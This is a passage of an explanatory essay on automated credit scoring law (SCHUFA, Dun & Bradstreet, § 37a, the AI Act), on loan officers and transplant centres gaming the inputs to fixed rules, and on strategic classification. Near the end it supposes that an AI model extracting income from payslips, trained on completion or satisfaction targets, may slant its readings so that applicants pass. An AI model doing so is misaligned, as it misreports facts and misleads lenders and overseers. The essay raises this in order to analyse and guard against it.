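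A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include the person's right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the result. People can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision.

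If the decision in OQ's case was the bank's refusal, SCHUFA had not made it, and Noguera notes that a bank employee had made the final choice. If the decision was the calculation of the score, no human had taken part in it.

The Court of Justice concluded that calculating a credit score is itself a decision if the score plays a determining role in another company's refusal of a loan. The GDPR does not define "decision", but under its preamble the word can include a "measure" that significantly affects someone, and the Court thought this broad enough to cover working out a person's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led to refusal in almost all cases, and the Court of Justice treated this as a determining role.

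The Court also considered who could explain a refusal if only the bank's action counted as a decision. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would have no duty to explain it. The bank might have that duty but could not fulfil it, because lenders generally don't know how an agency calculates its scores. Two companies could avoid explaining a result that a single company would have to explain if it did all the work itself. The same problem can arise wherever one organisation supplies the input and another applies the rule.

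### What "draws strongly" means

Under the ruling, calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court set no threshold for how strongly the company must rely on the score. It took the finding about refusals from the Wiesbaden court and did not itself examine lending practice.

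Even that finding is imprecise, because a bank can refuse almost everyone with a low score without the score changing the outcome in almost every case. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores. If 40 of the 98 also earned too little to qualify, the score changed the outcome for only 58. The Wiesbaden court seems to have meant that a low score almost always does change the outcome, because it observed that banks refused applicants with poor scores even when the loan otherwise looked worthwhile.

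German courts soon disagreed about what a consumer has to prove. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reviews the judgments of the following two years. The regional court in Bayreuth presumed that SCHUFA's scores have a determining influence, since the company is central to the credit market and lenders pay for its scores. SCHUFA failed to rebut the presumption, and the court awarded the claimant €3,000 for several violations. A court in Leipzig held that an abstract risk of such influence was enough. But the higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg wanted specific evidence that the score had determined the individual decision. They noted that lending law also requires banks to consider other factors, such as income and collateral, and dismissed the claims for lack of detail.

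The stricter approach follows the Court's wording, but it requires applicants to prove how a bank reached its decision, which they can rarely observe. The Bayreuth claimant had refusals that partly referred to the score, but someone who receives a letter without reasons has much less evidence. A presumption that the lender or agency can rebut seems fairer, because they have the records.

The dispute has also reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice. According to Ad Hoc News (2026), its judges took the preliminary view at a June 2026 hearing that consumers have a comprehensive right to information only when there is an automated decision, and that calculating a score is not necessarily one. They scheduled their judgment for 21 October.

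The test gives lenders a reason to change their procedures, or at least how they document them. PayTechLaw advises that a bank that doesn't want the score to count as decisive must show that it made an overall assessment in which the score was only a supporting factor, and that documented human involvement may help. One bank could comply by seriously weighing other evidence. Another could add requirements that almost everyone meets and have an employee confirm each result. Their records might look similar, but the score would still determine most of the second bank's decisions.

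### Does the ruling stretch the word "decision"?

In ordinary language SCHUFA decided nothing, because it has no contract with the applicant and can neither grant nor refuse a loan. In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the ruling but points out an odd consequence. The same score is a decision if one bank treats it as the only criterion, but not if another bank considers it alongside other evidence. The agency also has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not yet know whether a lender, an employer or an insurer will use the score, or how.

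The Court based its answer on the purpose of Article 22. A narrow reading would let companies escape its safeguards by dividing the work, even though the applicant would be just as affected. To avoid the practical difficulty, Genicot proposes treating every credit agency's score as a decision. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever the scores are for. Genicot's rule would be easier to apply, but it would apply regardless of who made the decision.

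The objection is also weaker on the facts of OQ's case. PPC Land reports that TeamBank used a scorecard made specifically for its instalment loans, which drew on the bank's own experience of defaults, and that it requested this score for every application. SCHUFA therefore had good reason to expect the bank to rely on it. Genicot's objection has more force for a standard score sold to thousands of companies. The ruling places the duty to explain a score on the company that is able to explain it, though "decision" may be an awkward name for a score.

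### What a company has to explain

The 2023 judgment left open what an adequate explanation contains. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian operator had refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet treated her as unable to afford it. When CK asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment.

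An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computing step meets this standard. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. CK might learn, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for longer. Such an explanation identifies the pivotal facts about her and is probably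 more useful to her than a formula. But it doesn't let her check whether the company is telling the truth, and in this case there were clear signs that the information she had received was wrong.

If a company considers part of the explanation a trade secret, the Court requires it to submit that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. The authority or court may therefore be able to check an input that neither the applicant nor the lender can.

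The Wiesbaden court ruled on OQ's case on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after the refusal. TeamBank argued that the score was one factor among many, including income and existing debts, but the court found that the bank relied on it enough for Article 22 to apply. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA must tell OQ which of her data it used, rank the factors by influence, and explain how changes to those factors would alter the score and why 85.96% counted as high risk. It may keep its formulas and statistical comparison groups secret. The court let the Hessian commissioner choose how to enforce this, and it allowed an appeal.

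The judgment required an explanation of the score, but it did not give OQ the loan and left the bank free to set its own cut-off.

### Germany writes rules for the score itself

Under the European ruling, SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions if its scoring was an automated decision. The German provision it relied on regulated only the use of scores, not their calculation, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the provision was compatible with EU law. In April 2026 the German parliament voted to replace the provision with a new § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, set to take effect on 20 November 2026.

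The Bundestag committee report *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) sets out and explains the conditions under which the new section authorises automated scoring. Companies may not calculate scores from a person's age, sex, name, address, social media data or payments into and out of bank accounts. They also may not score minors or use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. Every item they do use must be demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a recognised statistical method.

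A company that calculates scores must disclose on request the data and criteria it used, the weights of the most influential ones, how informative the score is and who received it. It must keep this information for a year. A person can also contest a decision based on a score and have a human decide.

Parliament has taken some control of the inputs to the model that produces the score, which is itself an input to the bank's rule. The industry association Bitkom (2026) complained that the European case had concerned only scores from outside agencies, and that neither a wider law nor a complete ban on address data was justified. The right-wing party AfD, which voted against the law, argued that leaving out useful data makes scores less informative. It also predicted that consumers would consent to the use of more data in return for better terms, since the GDPR's exception for consent remains.

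Permitted inputs can also reveal forbidden ones. SCHUFA's new score, introduced in March 2026, includes the age of a person's oldest credit card. A 22-year-old cannot have held a card for 15 years, so this criterion reveals something about age, which § 37a forbids companies to use directly. The criterion may also predict repayment well. The law leaves companies, authorities and courts to work out how much a permitted input may reveal about a forbidden one.

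The right to a human decision has a similar weakness. To estimate the cost of the law, the committee assumed that people make eight million requests for information a year, that 5% of them receive an unfavourable answer and that 5% of those contest it:

8,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 20,000

It estimated, for budgeting purposes, that each challenge would take 15 minutes, including the time to gather data and write a reply, though reviewers may take longer. The hotline staff in Allegheny could compensate for wrong scores because they had the original records and enough time to read them. A reviewer with 15 minutes and little information beyond the score will usually have no reason to depart from it.

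### A score that people can add up themselves

On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA launched a score that consumers can calculate for themselves. According to SCHUFA, the score is the sum of the points earned on twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999. Its earlier scores could draw on more than 250 factors. Companies and consumers also see the same number, which should prevent the kind of discrepancy that CK encountered in Austria.

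The new score is itself a fixed rule. SCHUFA still used statistics to choose the criteria and points, but anyone with the right data can repeat the calculation and check it for mistakes. If SCHUFA has recorded the wrong date for a house move, the person can see how many points they lost because of the error.

The European ruling was at least one source of pressure on SCHUFA, but it's hard to say how much of this change is due to it. SCHUFA says that consumer behaviour has changed since 2016, when its previous generation of scores appeared, and that people want transparency and control over their data. In *Umbruch in der Score-Welt*, a lecture on the reform, Blasek (2025) lists the European Court and the draft of § 37a among the reasons, along with criticism of scoring as a black box.

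SCHUFA's corporate customers have adopted the new score gradually. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, around 25% of the former users of its industry scores had switched, and the company expects about half of all customers to use the new score by the end of 2026. Banks generally need approval from their supervisor, and the transition runs until the end of 2028. In the meantime, many applicants will face a lender that uses one of the old scores.

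Some consumers have found the new score less clear than SCHUFA hoped. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the consumer federation vzbv, examines complaints that German advice centres received between March and May 2026. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts objected to his score of 695. Others had lost points after moving house or switching to a cheaper provider. Another could correct the recorded age of his address only with an official certificate that he would have to pay for. The centres selected striking cases, so the complaints can't show how common such problems are. They suggest, though, that people who can follow the arithmetic may still want to know why a criterion should count at all.

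The points table also doesn't include the score a lender requires. Someone with 695 points can work out how SCHUFA arrived at that number and still not know whether it is enough for a loan. The vzbv wants legislators to settle, among other things, how consumers can find out what a score means for their chances of getting a loan or a phone contract.

### Other legal tests for a model's contribution

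By contrast, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts some preparatory work from the duties it attaches to high-risk AI systems, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The Act classifies systems as high-risk when they are used for certain sensitive purposes, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. To qualify, the system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, look for departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgment, or only prepare for an assessment, for example by sorting files or translating documents.

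The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. A credit score is a profile, so SCHUFA's claim that it only prepared the bank's decision would fail under the AI Act too. The two laws differ more over systems that supply facts or summaries. Under the SCHUFA test, a court considers how strongly the recipient relied on the output in practice. Under Article 6(3), the developer first assesses its own system, largely by its intended task, and documents the result before selling it. A program that summarizes a loan file might look preparatory, but if it leaves out the applicant's second income, that may decide the case. One can dispute whether such a program also evaluates the person, as in the legal argument over AI summaries of asylum interviews.

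The Act originally set most of the high-risk rules to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would not rewrite the exemption or the exception for profiling. The Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR's provisions on automated decisions.

French constitutional law adds a condition about the rule itself. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council upheld a law that allowed public authorities to make some individual decisions entirely by algorithm, but it ruled that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the responsible authority's control and approval cannot be the sole basis for such a decision. Officials must also be able to explain in detail, and in terms the person affected can understand, how the system reached its result. A fixed rule easily satisfies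 the restriction on self-revision. But because that restriction covers only algorithms that are the sole basis of a decision, it might not apply to a self-revising model that supplies one input among several, even if that input often determines the outcome.

Colorado passed a law on AI in 2024, then postponed it in 2025 before it took effect. As passed, the law defined a high-risk system as one that makes a consequential decision, such as one about a loan, a job or housing, or is a "substantial factor" in making it. An AI system's output counted as a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome.

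That is close to a test of whether an input can ever be pivotal, and it covers more than the European test. If a bank requires only three passes out of five, so that the score is pivotal in 15% of cases, a German court might well find that the bank does not draw strongly on the score. Under Colorado's original wording, the score would still count because it can change the outcome for some applicants. Such a broad test is harder for lenders to avoid by adding requirements, but it also imposes duties on lenders whose models rarely change the outcome.

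## Loan officers and transplant centres that changed the inputs to a fixed rule

A SCHUFA score was one of five components in the credit rating that a large European bank used for consumer loans between 2008 and 2010. The others were a score for characteristics such as age and sex, two scores for the customer's existing accounts and loans at the bank, and a financial score based on income, costs, assets and liabilities. A formula combined the five into a rating from 1, the best, to 24, the worst. The bank's system rejected any application with a rating worse than a cut-off. The loan officer could not override the rejection or add a personal impression of the customer.

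But the loan officer entered the data. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, examined 242,011 applications at more than 1,000 of the bank's branches and found that many officers got around the rule by changing the data they entered.

### A log that few officers knew about

After a rejection, an officer could change any of the inputs and request a new rating. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt. One risk-management system archived all of them, but officers generally didn't know this, and the bank's risk managers had rarely used it. The archive held 442,255 attempts, an average of 1.83 per application.

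Officers had good reason to try again. Their bonus, worth up to 25% of their fixed salary, depended on the volume and terms of the loans they made but not on whether customers repaid. The fee for a successful application was about 20 times what an officer gained by improving a rating by one notch, so getting a customer past the cut-off mattered far more than any other improvement. The bank also ranked its officers against each other at least once a week. Nobody compared the figures with the documents before a loan went out, though the bank later checked a random sample of the paperwork.

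One application for a €4,000 loan, on the afternoon of 4 May 2009, shows what could happen. The cut-off at the time was 11.

| Time | Monthly income | Liabilities | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 pm | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Rejected by the system |
| 4:14 pm | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | Rejected by the system |
| 4:15:00 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passed, then rejected by the officer |
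| 4:15:31 pm | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | Rejected by the system |
| 4:16 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Accepted |

The officer first raised the customer's income by €50, but the application still failed. The officer then cut the recorded debt by €13,000 to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer nevertheless rejected that application and entered a debt of €19,000. When the system refused the loan again, the officer went back to €10,000 within a minute and booked it. Berg and colleagues call this a particularly striking case and conclude that €10,000 was clearly not the correction of a typing error. The bank's official record contained only the last entry, which showed a customer with a rating of 11 receiving a loan in accordance with the rule.

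### What happened when the cut-off moved

On 1 January 2009 the bank's managers, worried about the economy, tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11. They left the officers' sales targets unchanged, so the officers had to find the same amount of business among fewer eligible customers. The average number of attempts changed as follows:

| Rating at the first attempt | Attempts in 2008 (cut-off 14) | Attempts from 2009 (cut-off 11) |
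|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

In each period the number of attempts jumps just past the cut-off. In 2008, when customers rated 12 to 14 were acceptable, their applications took about two attempts. Once the same ratings meant rejection, officers made considerably more. They made fewer than before for customers rated 15, who were now further from the cut-off. Typing errors seem unlikely to explain why the number of attempts changed with the cut-off.

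About 16% of the applications that failed at the first attempt had passed by the last. The financial score rose between attempts, while the SCHUFA score hardly moved because officers could not change it. The managers kept some control, since most rejected applications stayed rejected and the bank stopped lending to customers with a final rating of 12 to 14. But the final ratings no longer meant quite what the managers had assumed when they chose the cut-off.

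Some of the extra attempts were no doubt honest corrections. To separate these from manipulation, Berg and colleagues looked at defaults in the first 12 months. If officers had only been correcting mistakes, the final rating should have been accurate and the number of attempts should not have predicted defaults. But an increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts, about 1.6, went with a relative increase in defaults of 10% to 15% in the paper's introduction and 12% to 16% in its detailed results. The average default rate was 2.5%.

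The difference appeared mostly among loans where changing an input could have changed the decision. In 2008, among loans with a final rating of exactly 14, 12.2% defaulted if the officer had made more than two attempts, compared with 7.1% if the officer had made one or two. From 2009, the corresponding default rates at rating 11 were 10.1% and 7.8%. Two notches inside the cut-off, default rates barely varied with the number of attempts in either period.

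Defaults were also more common when officers made their attempts in quick succession and when they reduced a customer's debts or costs. Officers need a document to support added income or assets, but they can reduce debts by leaving something out. The first rating predicted default, but the change between the first and last ratings added no useful information.

This evidence is indirect, since the researchers could not see what each customer actually owed. Applications that need several attempts may also come from people with complicated finances, although the analysis took account of many characteristics of the customer, loan and officer. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), says that manipulation was widespread among the officers and that low performers did more of it towards the end of the year. It estimates that the officers'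 incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

### Subprime lenders and the facts nobody reported

People can also undermine a model without entering any false numbers. Subprime mortgages are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. In the early 2000s, American lenders increasingly sold them to investors, a practice known as securitisation. The investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, but not what a careful lender might learn in an interview, such as that the borrower was likely to lose their job or that an appraiser had exaggerated the home's value.

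Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied securitised subprime loans from 1997 to 2006. As securitisation grew, lenders came to set interest rates using only the variables they reported to investors and ignored other information about whether a borrower would repay. In an earlier draft, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) found that the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio explained 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006.

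A lender who expects to sell a loan gains little from an interview, because investors will not pay more for what they can't verify. Suppose that 100 applicants have the same credit score. Eighty of them each have a 5% risk of default, and the other 20 have a 40% risk. A lender who keeps its loans interviews everyone and turns away 15 of the risky 20. It makes 85 loans and can expect 6 defaults:

(80 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.40) / 85 = 7%

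A lender who skips the interviews makes all 100 loans and can expect 12 defaults:

(80 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.40) / 100 = 12%

A model fitted to the first lender's loans will predict 7% for this credit score. When lenders stop interviewing, the model still predicts 7% for the same score, but the true rate is 12%. The score had predicted well partly because of the lenders' unrecorded judgment.

Rajan and colleagues found this kind of failure when they fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. The model underpredicted defaults from 2001 onwards, and the error grew as securitisation increased. The error was largest for borrowers with low credit scores and large loans relative to the value of the home, for whom an interview would have been most useful. It was smaller for borrowers who had fully documented their job, income and assets. As a check, they also fitted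 a model to part of the earlier period and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation had grown so much, and found an average error of about zero.

Falling house prices probably explain some of the later defaults, but the model also underpredicted defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising. About half of the error remained after the researchers accounted for changes in house prices. In November 2007 the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its own model's predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%, after investors had already bought the loans.

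Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relationships estimated from past data can break down when a change of policy leads people to behave differently. This is one way a prediction can alter what it predicts. Most of the research favouring formulas compared them with experts on cases that neither had influenced, so a formula that beat an expert in such a test may still get worse once people change their behaviour in response to it.

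### A second reviewer who is paid differently

Banks have long required a second person's approval to keep loan officers from lending too much. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, tested this practice on about 75,000 mortgage applications at a major European bank between 2008 and 2011. The loan officer entered the data, and a system sorted the applications by credit rating and loan size relative to property value. Officers could approve the safer applications themselves. The riskier ones, 11% of the total, went to a risk manager, who made the final decision, usually within a day or two.

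Loan officers earned more if they lent more, while risk managers had a fixed salary and took the blame if too many loans went bad. The risk managers never spoke to applicants, but they received all the documents and could question the officer. In one case, a risk manager refused a loan for an old house that clearly needed refurbishment, because nobody had included the cost of the work and the applicants' income could not have covered it.

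Berg found that involving a risk manager reduced defaults by more than 50%. The study compared similar applications on either side of the threshold for review. It also compared loans from before and after May 2009, when the bank began sending more types of loan to risk managers. Defaults fell sharply among the newly reviewed types, with no similar drop among the others.

Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw, so they must have chosen their refusals rather well. If 100 applications would have led to 5 defaults and a reviewer refuses 20, halving the default rate requires that the other 80 produce no more than 2 defaults. At least 3 of the 5 future defaulters must be among the 20 refused. The reviewers may have chosen less well than this, because officers who expected a review may have stopped submitting their weakest cases. We also can't tell from default rates how many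 of the refused applicants would have repaid.

The risk managers had more information than the formula used. Like the hotline staff in Allegheny County, they had the original documents, so they could find a cost that the officer had left out. They also had no reason to overlook it. The case therefore doesn't contradict the research on expert judgment, although Berg discusses it as a counterexample.

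Loan officers could get around this remedy by changing the data they entered, because those data determined whether an application needed review. Berg dealt with this in the analysis by using the first data the officer entered instead of the last. A bank could do the same when deciding which applications need review.

### Treatments that move patients up the list for a heart

Hospitals that seek donor hearts for their patients also supply the inputs to a rule that ranks those patients. In October 2018 the United States replaced its three priority levels for adults with six, called statuses, to separate the most urgent patients from the rest. A patient's status depends largely on treatment. *Recent advances in heart transplantation* lists the proposed levels. Patients on ECMO, a machine that pumps and oxygenates blood outside the body, are in status 1. Patients with a balloon pump, a device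 in the main artery that inflates and deflates to assist the heart, are in status 2, and certain patients on drugs that strengthen the heartbeat are in status 3.

Treatment is a reasonable sign of how ill someone is, as long as doctors choose it for medical reasons alone. The reform's designers knew that treatment might stop being a reasonable sign. According to *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, they standardised several medical definitions to reduce the effect of differences between hospitals' practices. For some treatments, patients also had to meet criteria for cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood.

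Transplant centres changed their practice within months of the new rules. In *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020) compared patients listed between December 2018 and April 2019 with patients from the same months a year earlier, whom they reclassified under the new rules. The share of patients listed with balloon pumps rose by 4 percentage points and the share with ECMO by 1.2, while the share on low doses of heart-strengthening drugs fell by 18. The share listed at Status 2 was 14 percentage points higher than expected.

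Ran, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy*, followed the change until February 2020. Based on earlier practice, about 7% of candidates should have been in the top two statuses, but transplant centres listed 25.5% there. After adjusting for patient characteristics, the researchers found significantly more high-priority listings than expected at 91 of 96 centres, so a few unscrupulous hospitals cannot explain the result. The excess ranged from 4.8 to 50.4 percentage points, which means a patient's priority depended partly on which hospital listed them.

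None of this proves that doctors gave patients unnecessary treatment. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compares high-urgency patients who were not on ECMO before and after the reform. The share with a balloon pump rose from 12% to 42%. Average time on the waiting list fell from 71 to 19 days and mortality on the list from 19% to 7%, while survival three years after a transplant barely changed. Perhaps the new system got hearts to very ill patients sooner. But if centres were also moving less ill patients into the group, that would also have lowered its mortality, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two explanations.

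### Exceptions that take effect before anyone reviews them

A centre can also request an exception to give a patient a higher status than the standard criteria assign for their condition and treatment. It must argue that the patient's case is as urgent as others with that status. The reform was meant to make exceptions less common by adding levels and including the most frequent reasons for exceptions in the standard criteria, but the share of listings with exceptions grew to between 30% and 40%.

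The patient receives the higher status as soon as the centre submits the request. A regional board of transplant professionals reviews the request afterwards. If the board refuses, the centre can appeal to the board and then to a national committee, and the patient keeps the higher status in the meantime.

Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, examined 11,508 candidates for whom centres requested exceptions between October 2018 and May 2025. Requests took a median of three days to reach the board, and 3,007 of the candidates (26.1%) already had a new heart when the board received the request. A preprint of the study (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) had found nearly the same proportion, 25.2%, among 8,269 candidates.

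The boards later refused the requests of 174 patients who had already received a transplant. A board can't take back a heart, so for these patients the review had no practical effect. For 163 of them, Ahn and colleagues could work out who else might have been offered the heart. They counted 11,374 candidates who would have ranked higher without the exception, about 70 per heart. Within six weeks, 1.4% of those candidates had died or become too ill for a transplant. Each heart could have saved only one person, so the exceptions didn't necessarily cause all these deaths.

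The boards approved 96.9% of requests, which could mean that most requests are justified or that the boards are lenient. Patients with exceptions generally have a lower risk of dying on the waiting list than patients who meet the standard criteria for the same status. But *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* finds that this holds only for statuses 1 and 2, and that exception patients there still die much more often than patients in the lower statuses. It concludes that exceptions are "roughly appropriately placed" among the six levels.

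Since 2019, a national board has reviewed certain exception requests for American liver transplants in advance. Decisions have become faster and approvals rarer, with no effect on mortality among waiting patients. This is evidence against the usual argument for reviewing requests afterwards, which is that some patients would die while waiting for an answer. Ahn and colleagues offer weaker evidence from heart transplants, where only 1.1% of patients died or became too ill before the request reached their review board. That figure may understate the risk of prior review, because these patients already had the higher status and many got a heart quickly.

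By August 2025 the heart committee of the national transplant network, OPTN, agreed that the exception system was under strain. Its minutes (OPTN, 2025) cite growing volume and perceived misuse that carried no consequences. Members suggested reviewing requests in advance, replacing the regional boards with a national one and setting time limits on exceptions. The network had also scheduled stricter criteria for balloon pumps and similar devices to take effect in September 2025. The December agenda of OPTN's *Heart Transplantation Committee* (2025) lists the changes to exceptions and review boards as still being planned.

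Another option is to rank patients by inputs that hospitals can't easily change. The committee discussed adding a medical risk score, and Britain already uses a calculated score to rank patients for donor livers. Ahn and colleagues favour a score based on five blood measurements and two items about mechanical support. They describe it as independent of the choice of treatment, but that is not entirely true because one of the two support items records whether the patient is on ECMO. Under this score, though, a balloon pump would no longer move a patient up the list.

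### When it pays to change an input

Computer scientists study this behaviour under the name strategic classification. In the simplest version, a decision-maker announces a rule with a cut-off. Each candidate then compares the gain from crossing the cut-off with the cost of changing an input enough to do so, and makes the change if

gain from crossing > cost per point × points short of the cut-off

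Suppose a bank approves customers with at least 60 points. An approval is worth €100 to the officer who enters the data, and each point of exaggeration costs the officer €20 in effort and risk of discovery. The officer then gains from exaggerating only if the customer is less than five points short, so a customer with a true score of 56 gets a loan and a customer with 54 does not.

The bank could anticipate this and raise the cut-off to 65, but no single cut-off is right for both honest officers and those who exaggerate. If all officers exaggerate when it helps them, a cut-off of 65 gives the bank roughly the customers it wanted, since only those with a true score above 60 can reach it. An honest officer, though, will report a customer's 62 points as 62, and the system will refuse a loan that the bank would have liked to make. If the cut-off stays at 60, honest officers' customers get the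 right result, but officers who exaggerate get loans for customers with a true score of 56.

The bank can do better by reducing what officers gain from changing inputs or by making the inputs harder to change. For example, it can base bonuses on repayment as well as volume, check documents before it pays out a loan, or rely more on inputs that are hard to change. At the European bank, officers made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account records that officers could not edit.

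In the basic model, candidates know the rule, and companies give this as one reason for keeping their scoring methods secret. But an officer who can try again without penalty doesn't need to know the formula. In the case of the €4,000 loan, five attempts were enough to learn that €19,000 of debt was too much and €10,000 was not. Secrecy does little to prevent manipulation if people can test the rule as often as they like, and honest applicants lose the chance to find a mistake.

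The model also counts every change to an input as a pure loss, although some changes are real improvements. A customer who pays off €13,000 of debt becomes a safer borrower, which doesn't happen when a loan officer deletes the same debt from the form. A balloon pump is somewhere in between, because it is real treatment that may help the patient but also adds risks.

### Gaming or advocacy?

Doctors who choose a treatment with transplant priority in mind may be trying to keep a patient alive, a defence that the loan officers, who were earning a bonus, lack. *The Blurred Line Between Gaming and Patient Advocacy* (Khazanie and Drazner, 2019) treats such choices as an instance of the classic ethical question of how to weigh the benefit to one recipient against a possibly greater good for everyone on the list.

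The case for the doctors is fairly strong. A physician's first duty is to the patient she is treating, and six status levels can't describe every patient accurately. Some candidates, for example, have immune systems that would reject most donor hearts, so they wait much longer than their status suggests. Ahn and colleagues, despite their criticism, want to keep exceptions for people like these. And a doctor who holds back when doctors at nearly every other centre don't will mostly disadvantage her own patients.

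The supply of hearts does not grow when everyone does this. If two equally ill patients both get a balloon pump, their relative priority stays the same, but each has taken the risk of the device. If only one of them has a doctor willing to use it, that patient moves ahead for a reason unrelated to need. The defence is also stronger for choosing the more intensive of two acceptable treatments, which is a medical judgment, than for telling a review board that a patient is more urgent than the doctor believes, which is a false statement whatever the motive.

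Advocacy can work well if somebody argues the other side before the decision. Berg compares the mortgage bank to a court, where the defence and the prosecution each make the best case they can. The loan officer can push for a customer because a risk manager will look for reasons to refuse. In heart allocation, centres push for their patients, but nobody speaks for the other candidates until the higher status has taken effect. Moving the review before that point would be more realistic than asking doctors to stop advocating.

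### What this means when a model supplies the inputs

Whoever supplies the inputs to a rule can influence its result, and when staff cannot override the rule, that is their only way to influence it. Hotline staff in Allegheny County could openly depart from the score, and the record showed when they did. The European bank's loan officers could not depart from theirs, so some of them used their discretion by changing the data. These decisions were much harder to find because they looked like ordinary applications of the rule.

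An AI model that reads payslips and fills in a customer's income does a job that loan officers did. If the company that trains the model judges it by how many applications it completes or how satisfied the customers are, it may learn to read unclear documents in ways that get people past the cut-off. A model trained only to match what the documents contain is less likely to err in that direction. The training target therefore influences the model somewhat as a pay scheme influences employees, and the people who write the rule may have no say in choosing it.

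Staff and applicants can also steer the result through a model that has no tendency of its own. The bank's officers had to invent a lower debt, but someone with a language model may only have to run it again. Suppose that a borderline applicant would pass on 30% of runs because the model's output varies slightly. If a member of staff can run the model four times and keep the best result, the chance of at least one pass is

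1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

Small differences in a model's score between runs are mostly harmless when each case gets one score, but when people can choose among several, they can pick the one that favours the decision they want. People who write the documents a model reads can also influence its output, even without access to the model or the rule.

Organisations can guard against some of this with little effort by recording every attempt, using the first one unless somebody documents a correction, and checking for an unusual number of cases just inside the cut-off. The European bank already had the necessary records. Its managers could have counted the attempts for customers rated 12 in the first months of 2009 and seen that the number had risen by more than 40%.

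## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Loan officers and transplant centres influenced a rule by changing its inputs. But if a model predicts something other than what its users want to know, its score can misdirect a rule even when all the data are correct and nobody is cheating. This happened with a score American hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care.

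Care-management programmes give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals must choose whom to enrol, and many use commercial scores to find the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used scores, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The study does not name the product, but Government Technology identifies it as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro.

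The hospital's rule had two cut-offs. It automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score, roughly the top 3%, for enrolment. It referred those at or above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who received information from the patients' medical records and insurance claims and considered whether the programme would help them.

### How equal scores came to mean unequal illness

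The score's stated purpose was to predict complex health needs, but the model was trained to predict a patient's total medical costs in the coming year. It did this using the previous year's insurance claims, including the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs. The manufacturer deliberately left out race.

The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

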